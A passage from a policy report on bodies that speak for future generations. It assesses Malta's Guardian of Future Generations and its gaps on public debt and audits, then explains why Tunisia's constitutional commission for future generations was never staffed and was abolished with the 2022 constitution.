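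The Guardian has since announced two more projects. In one, it will work with a social welfare agency to collect older people's experiences of urban life through designs for street furniture and old and new photographs. In the other, it and the charity Caritas Malta will ask students who took part in a 2023/24 school initiative how their views have changed. Both projects are to produce recommendations, and the second is to include a report on how children can take part in decisions.

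By August 2026, after that year's election, the ministry had become the Ministry for Energy, the Environment and the Regeneration of the Grand Harbour. The Guardian's website uses this name and still lists Scicluna as chairperson, with Natalia Bezzina, Ian Ellul, Michela Scalpello and Mariella Schembri as the other members. Unlike the 2013 election, this one therefore does not seem to have led to a new commission.

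### The criticism over public debt

In October 2025 Carmel Cacopardo criticised the Guardian for its silence on public debt. He had called for a guardian in 2011, as a Green spokesman. He is right about the current commission's published programme, as neither its strategy nor its three projects deals with public finance. But the criticism does not apply to the first commission, which asked ministries about pensions and the fiscal framework in 2014.

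The Guardian's silence also mattered less under Mizzi, when there was less to object to because the government ran budget surpluses and its debt fell as a share of the economy. The pandemic then pushed government debt from 40.7% of national income at the end of 2019 to 53.3% in 2020, and the government expected it to reach 61.3% in 2021. It estimated the cost of its emergency measures at about €1.6 billion over two years.

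A guardian need not have opposed this borrowing, since it protected jobs and businesses and may later have benefited children whose parents kept their jobs. But the people who will repay the debt had no say in it, and the Guardian could have asked how the government planned to bring the debt back down. Someone may have raised this question at the 2020 conference, which covered economic problems, but the government's account does not mention it.

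The Act partly justifies a strategy from Scicluna's commission that leaves out public finance for four years. Half of the Act's aim is fairness among people living now, which clearly covers better public spaces for children, older people and those with disabilities, and the Act does not require the Guardian to comment on the budget. But the other half is fairness between generations, and the Act reserves one of the five seats for someone who knows business and the economy. Although a commission may choose its priorities, this strategy neglects one of the main ways one generation can pass its costs to another.

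The 2026 budget shows how the two aims can conflict. It raised pensions and children's allowances and cut taxes, particularly for families with children, according to the Government of Malta's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2025* (2026). These measures help many people who need money now, but later taxpayers will bear part of the cost if the government borrows to pay for them. Officials matched more than 400 measures in that budget to the UN's goals. Such matches can show that a higher pension reduces poverty, but counting them does not show whether the budget is fair to the people who will inherit the debt. Cacopardo's complaint is strongest here, because no other body under the Act has the specific task of safeguarding future generations.

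### Results on the ten tasks

The table compares the Guardian's ten statutory tasks with the results visible in its own and the government's accounts of its work.

| Task | Visible results |
|---|---|
| Promote sustainable development in policy-making and legislation | The policy document on public spaces, but no comment on a bill |
| Spread its principles through society | Conferences in 2018, 2020 and 2021, and the touring exhibition |
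| Bring its concepts into the private sector | None |
| Encourage voluntary organisations to take part | Joint projects with the Gabriel Caruana Foundation and Caritas Malta |
| Build a scientific research network | Research in three towns, but no lasting network |
| Consider policy requests from the public | None, although residents gave their views in the three towns |
| Develop audits | None |
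| Propose goals and actions to government entities | The recommendations on public spaces |
| Ask government entities for data | The inquiry of 2014 |
| Direct the focus of the competent authority | None |

The lack of audits is the most serious gap, because an audit would give the Guardian evidence for its proposals and give ministers something specific to answer. The gap has been harder to excuse since April 2025, when Malta's National Statistics Office opened a website with checked data on each of the UN's goals. The Guardian could now begin an audit of water use, for example, without waiting for a ministry to reply. It would still need staff, and the Guardian's own website lists only a secretary.

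## What became of Tunisia's commission

Tunisia's parliament passed the commission's organic law in 2019, more than five years after the constitution provided for the commission, but the commission never got any members. Parliament had to call for candidates and elect members, who would then have needed a budget, staff and a forum before they could give a first opinion. The parliament that passed the law did not call for candidates before its term ended, and the next one does not seem to have done so either.

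### Five years to a law

Most of the delay came before the bill reached parliament. The constitution dates from January 2014, and the government took more than four and a half years to produce bill 69, which reached parliament on 9 October 2018, according to Al Bawsala (2020), a Tunisian group that monitors parliament. A committee worked on the bill from 8 November 2018 to 13 May 2019, the full house took it up on 22 May, and members adopted it on 13 June, eight months after it reached parliament.

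The government may have been waiting for the law on common rules for all five constitutional bodies. Parliament first adopted that law in July 2017. Chawki Tabib, who headed the existing anti-corruption authority, complained that amendments had removed its substance and made it unconstitutional, as L'Économiste Maghrébin (2017) reported. The final version, which the Council of Europe's legal advisers list as *Loi organique n° 2018-47 du 7 août 2018* (2019), came two months before bill 69. But the government could have moved sooner, since it had sent parliament a bill on the human rights commission in June 2016, before there were any common rules.

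Members of parliament first disagreed about which committee should handle the bill. It went to the committee on industry, energy and the environment, although the committee on public administration claimed it and some members thought it belonged with rights and freedoms. Members of the industry committee then could not agree on what "sustainable development" and "the rights of future generations" meant. They left both terms undefined, although civil society groups had suggested definitions and Hammami Marrakchi and Baccouche had asked for them at the hearing on 1 February.

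The committee raised the number of council members from three to nine, as the two jurists wanted. It spent most of its time on the forum, because every organisation wanted a seat. Its members tried to keep only organisations with a direct connection to the subject, but failed to reduce the number.

The bill's original text, legislation-securite.tn's *Draft Organic Law 2018/69* (2018), contained a safeguard that the constitution lacked. When the government sent parliament a bill on economic, social or environmental matters, it had to attach the commission's opinion and explain any decision not to follow it. The constituent assembly had removed a similar duty from its own draft before 2014. The article in the 2018 bill also gave the commission one month to comment on a bill, not two. If this article survived in the final law, the government would have found it harder to ignore the commission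 than article 129 alone suggests.

Before the final vote, the parliamentary groups held informal meetings to settle their remaining differences. Only the Islamist party Ennahda and the National Coalition, which supported the prime minister, came to the second meeting. The left-wing Popular Front joined them later. An organic law needed an absolute majority, so at least 109 of the 217 members must have voted for the bill.

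The vote took place eight days before the Venice Commission met to adopt its opinion on the bill, so the finished opinion came too late to affect it. The Venice Commission's notice *TUNISIA* records that a delegation had visited Tunis to discuss the draft with the authorities and civil society, so members of parliament may have heard some of its views. The July date usually given for the law is probably when the president signed it or the official gazette published it.

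### An election that never began

Under the bill, the Speaker of parliament would open applications by a published decision. A committee would score the applicants and send a ranked list to the full house. Rejected applicants could object to the committee and then appeal to two administrative courts in turn, which could take about six weeks. Members would vote in secret, with as many rounds as needed to fill the council. Each winner would need two-thirds of the house, or 145 votes.

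Al Bawsala found that parliament had not started the election process, and attributed this to the late adoption of the law. The last session ended on 31 July 2019, seven weeks after the vote, which would have left almost no time for anything except the objections and appeals. Because the bill had taken so long to produce, parliament would not have had time for an election even if it had been eager to hold one.

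The commission could not have a budget without members, because the bill required its council to approve a draft budget and its chair to authorise spending. Parliament had, however, adopted a new budget law in January 2019, after leaving it pending for more than three years. The law was meant to strengthen the financial independence of the constitutional bodies.

Even a successful election would not have produced an opinion quickly. The chair had to appoint the forum, which could not meet unless two-thirds of its members attended. Appointing and convening about a hundred members from unions, professions, public agencies, political parties and town councils could alone have taken months.

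There is no sign that the parliament elected in October 2019 ever called for candidates for the commission, or that anyone took office. The Council of Europe's Tunis office includes the commission in a completed programme of support for Tunisia's independent bodies, but its web page for the commission has only a title.

### Indifference or deadlock

Parliament also failed to fill most of the other institutions that the constitution had created, so the commission's empty seats may not reflect a particular lack of concern for future generations. The table, based mainly on Al Bawsala's account, shows how far each institution had got by the end of July 2019.

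| Institution | Its law | Election of members |
|---|---|---|
| Elections commission | Kept its law of 2012 | Parliament filled three seats and chose a president in January 2019 |
| Anti-corruption commission | Adopted in 2017 | Three votes in July 2019 elected nobody |
| Human rights commission | Adopted in October 2018 | No final list of candidates after 26 committee meetings |
| The Tunisian commission | Adopted in June 2019 | No call for candidates |
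| Broadcasting commission | Bill still in committee | Could not begin |
| Constitutional Court | Adopted in 2015 | Parliament had elected one of the four judges it was to choose |

Members' absence was part of the problem. When parliament first voted on the anti-corruption commission, on 3 July 2019, only 159 members took part. Ten cast blank ballots and six spoiled theirs, leaving 143 valid votes, too few to elect anyone even if all had gone to the same candidate. Essabiti's *Tunisia assembly approves creation of rights commission* reports that parliament passed the human rights law unanimously with 144 votes, which was one fewer than it would have needed to elect a member of the commission that law created.

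The Constitutional Court is the best comparison, because politicians had urgent reasons to want it. Under the constitution, parliament, the president and the council of the judiciary were each to choose four of its twelve judges, and the court should have existed by October 2015. *Les effets de l'absence de la Cour constitutionnelle pendant la législature 2014-2019* (Democracy Reporting International, 2019) reports that parliament failed to fill the last three of its four places despite three calls for candidates and eight sittings. In late June 2019 President Béji Caïd Essebsi fell seriously ill. Only the court, which still did not exist, could declare the presidency vacant. Parliament voted again on 10 and 18 July but elected nobody, and the president died on 25 July. Members who would not fill a court in these circumstances were unlikely to fill a commission that could only give advice.

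Many members blamed the two-thirds rule. An observer of parliament disputed this in Inkyfada's *Without a Constitutional Court, "We Have No Defence Against Authoritarianism"*, pointing out that in 2017 three members of the elections commission easily won two-thirds, while the choice of its president, which needed only 109 votes, stalled. The observer called the problem "a question of political will". Al Bawsala drew the same conclusion from the successful vote of January 2019.

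That vote also suggests that the will of party leaders was not enough. In March 2018 the leaders of the parliamentary groups signed an agreed list of candidates for the Constitutional Court, but in the secret ballot their members elected only one of the four. To prevent a repeat in the vote for the elections commission, parliament's bureau gave each group ballot papers with the official stamp in a different place, so that the leaders could tell which group had cast each vote. Some members objected that this violated the secrecy of the ballot, but the groups kept to their agreement.

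Party leaders also had less control over their members of parliament by then. Nidaa Tounes, the late president's party, had started the term with 86 members and finished it with 26. Agreements between parties were less reliable when members kept changing party. The elections commission was an exception partly because every party needed it to run the elections that autumn, while none needed the commission for future generations in the same way.

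The general deadlock would probably have left the commission without members even if its law had come earlier. The subject's low priority still mattered, because it explains why the commission never reached even a failed vote. The government sent parliament the human rights bill more than two years before the bill on future generations, and the anti-corruption law came nearly two years before the commission's.

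The deadlock also harmed the commission more than the other four bodies, because they had predecessors that could continue some of their work, while no existing authority was responsible for speaking for future generations. Tunisia already had authorities for elections, broadcasting and corruption, as well as a human rights committee under a 2008 law, which appears in the Council of Europe's *Avis de la commission de Venise pour la Tunisie*, a list of legal opinions on the country.

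### The end of the 2014 constitution

Nobody could lawfully amend the constitution until the court existed, which made article 129 very secure for a time. Caïd Essebsi had wanted to revise the constitution and, according to Democracy Reporting International, considered its new bodies too independent. Hostility to such bodies therefore predated the presidency of his successor, Kais Saied, a professor of constitutional law elected in October 2019.

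On 25 July 2021 Saied declared a state of exception and suspended parliament. He then governed by decree and later dissolved parliament. *The Assembly of the Representatives of the People 2023* (2023), a report by the Tunisian watchdog Raqaba Observatory, examines these events in judging whether the new parliament is legitimate. Article 80 of the 2014 constitution allowed the Speaker or thirty members of parliament to ask the Constitutional Court, after thirty days, whether the emergency still justified the president's powers. But the court still did not exist, and Nawaat (2021), an independent news site, had written that February that there seemed to be no will to create it. Parliament's failure to elect judges to the court had removed one of the few legal checks on the president.

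Saied replaced the 2014 constitution with a new one, which voters approved in a referendum on 25 July 2022, exactly a year after the suspension. The new text keeps only one of the five independent constitutional bodies, the elections commission. It drops Article 129 and the commission for future generations.

Even the elections commission, which survived, lost much of its independence. Saied had already changed its law by a decree of 21 April 2022, which gave him the power to appoint its members. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the Constitutional and Legislative Framework* (2022) reviewed the decree a month later. The elections commission still operates, and in May 2026 its council was checking candidates for a by-election in Tunis, according to ISIE's *Meeting of the Council of the Independent High Authority for Elections* (2026).

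The new constitution still requires the state to protect cultural heritage for future generations, as the 2014 constitution did. Article 48 adds a duty to preserve the country's scarce water for them, which is more specific than most of what the old constitution contained. But the new constitution does not provide for a body like the one in the 2014 constitution, which could have objected to a plan that emptied an aquifer, for example.

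The 2019 organic law seems to have lost its constitutional basis without being formally repealed. Its first article, at least in the bill, described the commission as an independent constitutional body, and the constitution no longer provides for one in this field. Parliament could still create a commission by statute, as Malta did, but it would lack constitutional protection.

### The work that remained

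No institution has clearly inherited the commission's task. The Tunisian Ministry of the Environment's *Projet de code de l'environnement* (2023), a new draft of the long-planned environmental code, lists fairness between generations, a just transition and climate justice among its fundamental principles. If parliament adopts fairness between generations as a principle, judges and ministries could use it to interpret other rules, but only when someone raises it.

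The closest equivalent is a committee of the present parliament, which first met in March 2023. The committee deals with strategic planning and sustainable development, but also with transport, infrastructure and urban planning. According to a parliamentary bulletin, ARP (2026), it has held joint meetings with a committee on development plans and projects. The authorities would have had to consult the commission on plans of this kind. However, the committee's members are sitting politicians who depend on the votes of people alive today.
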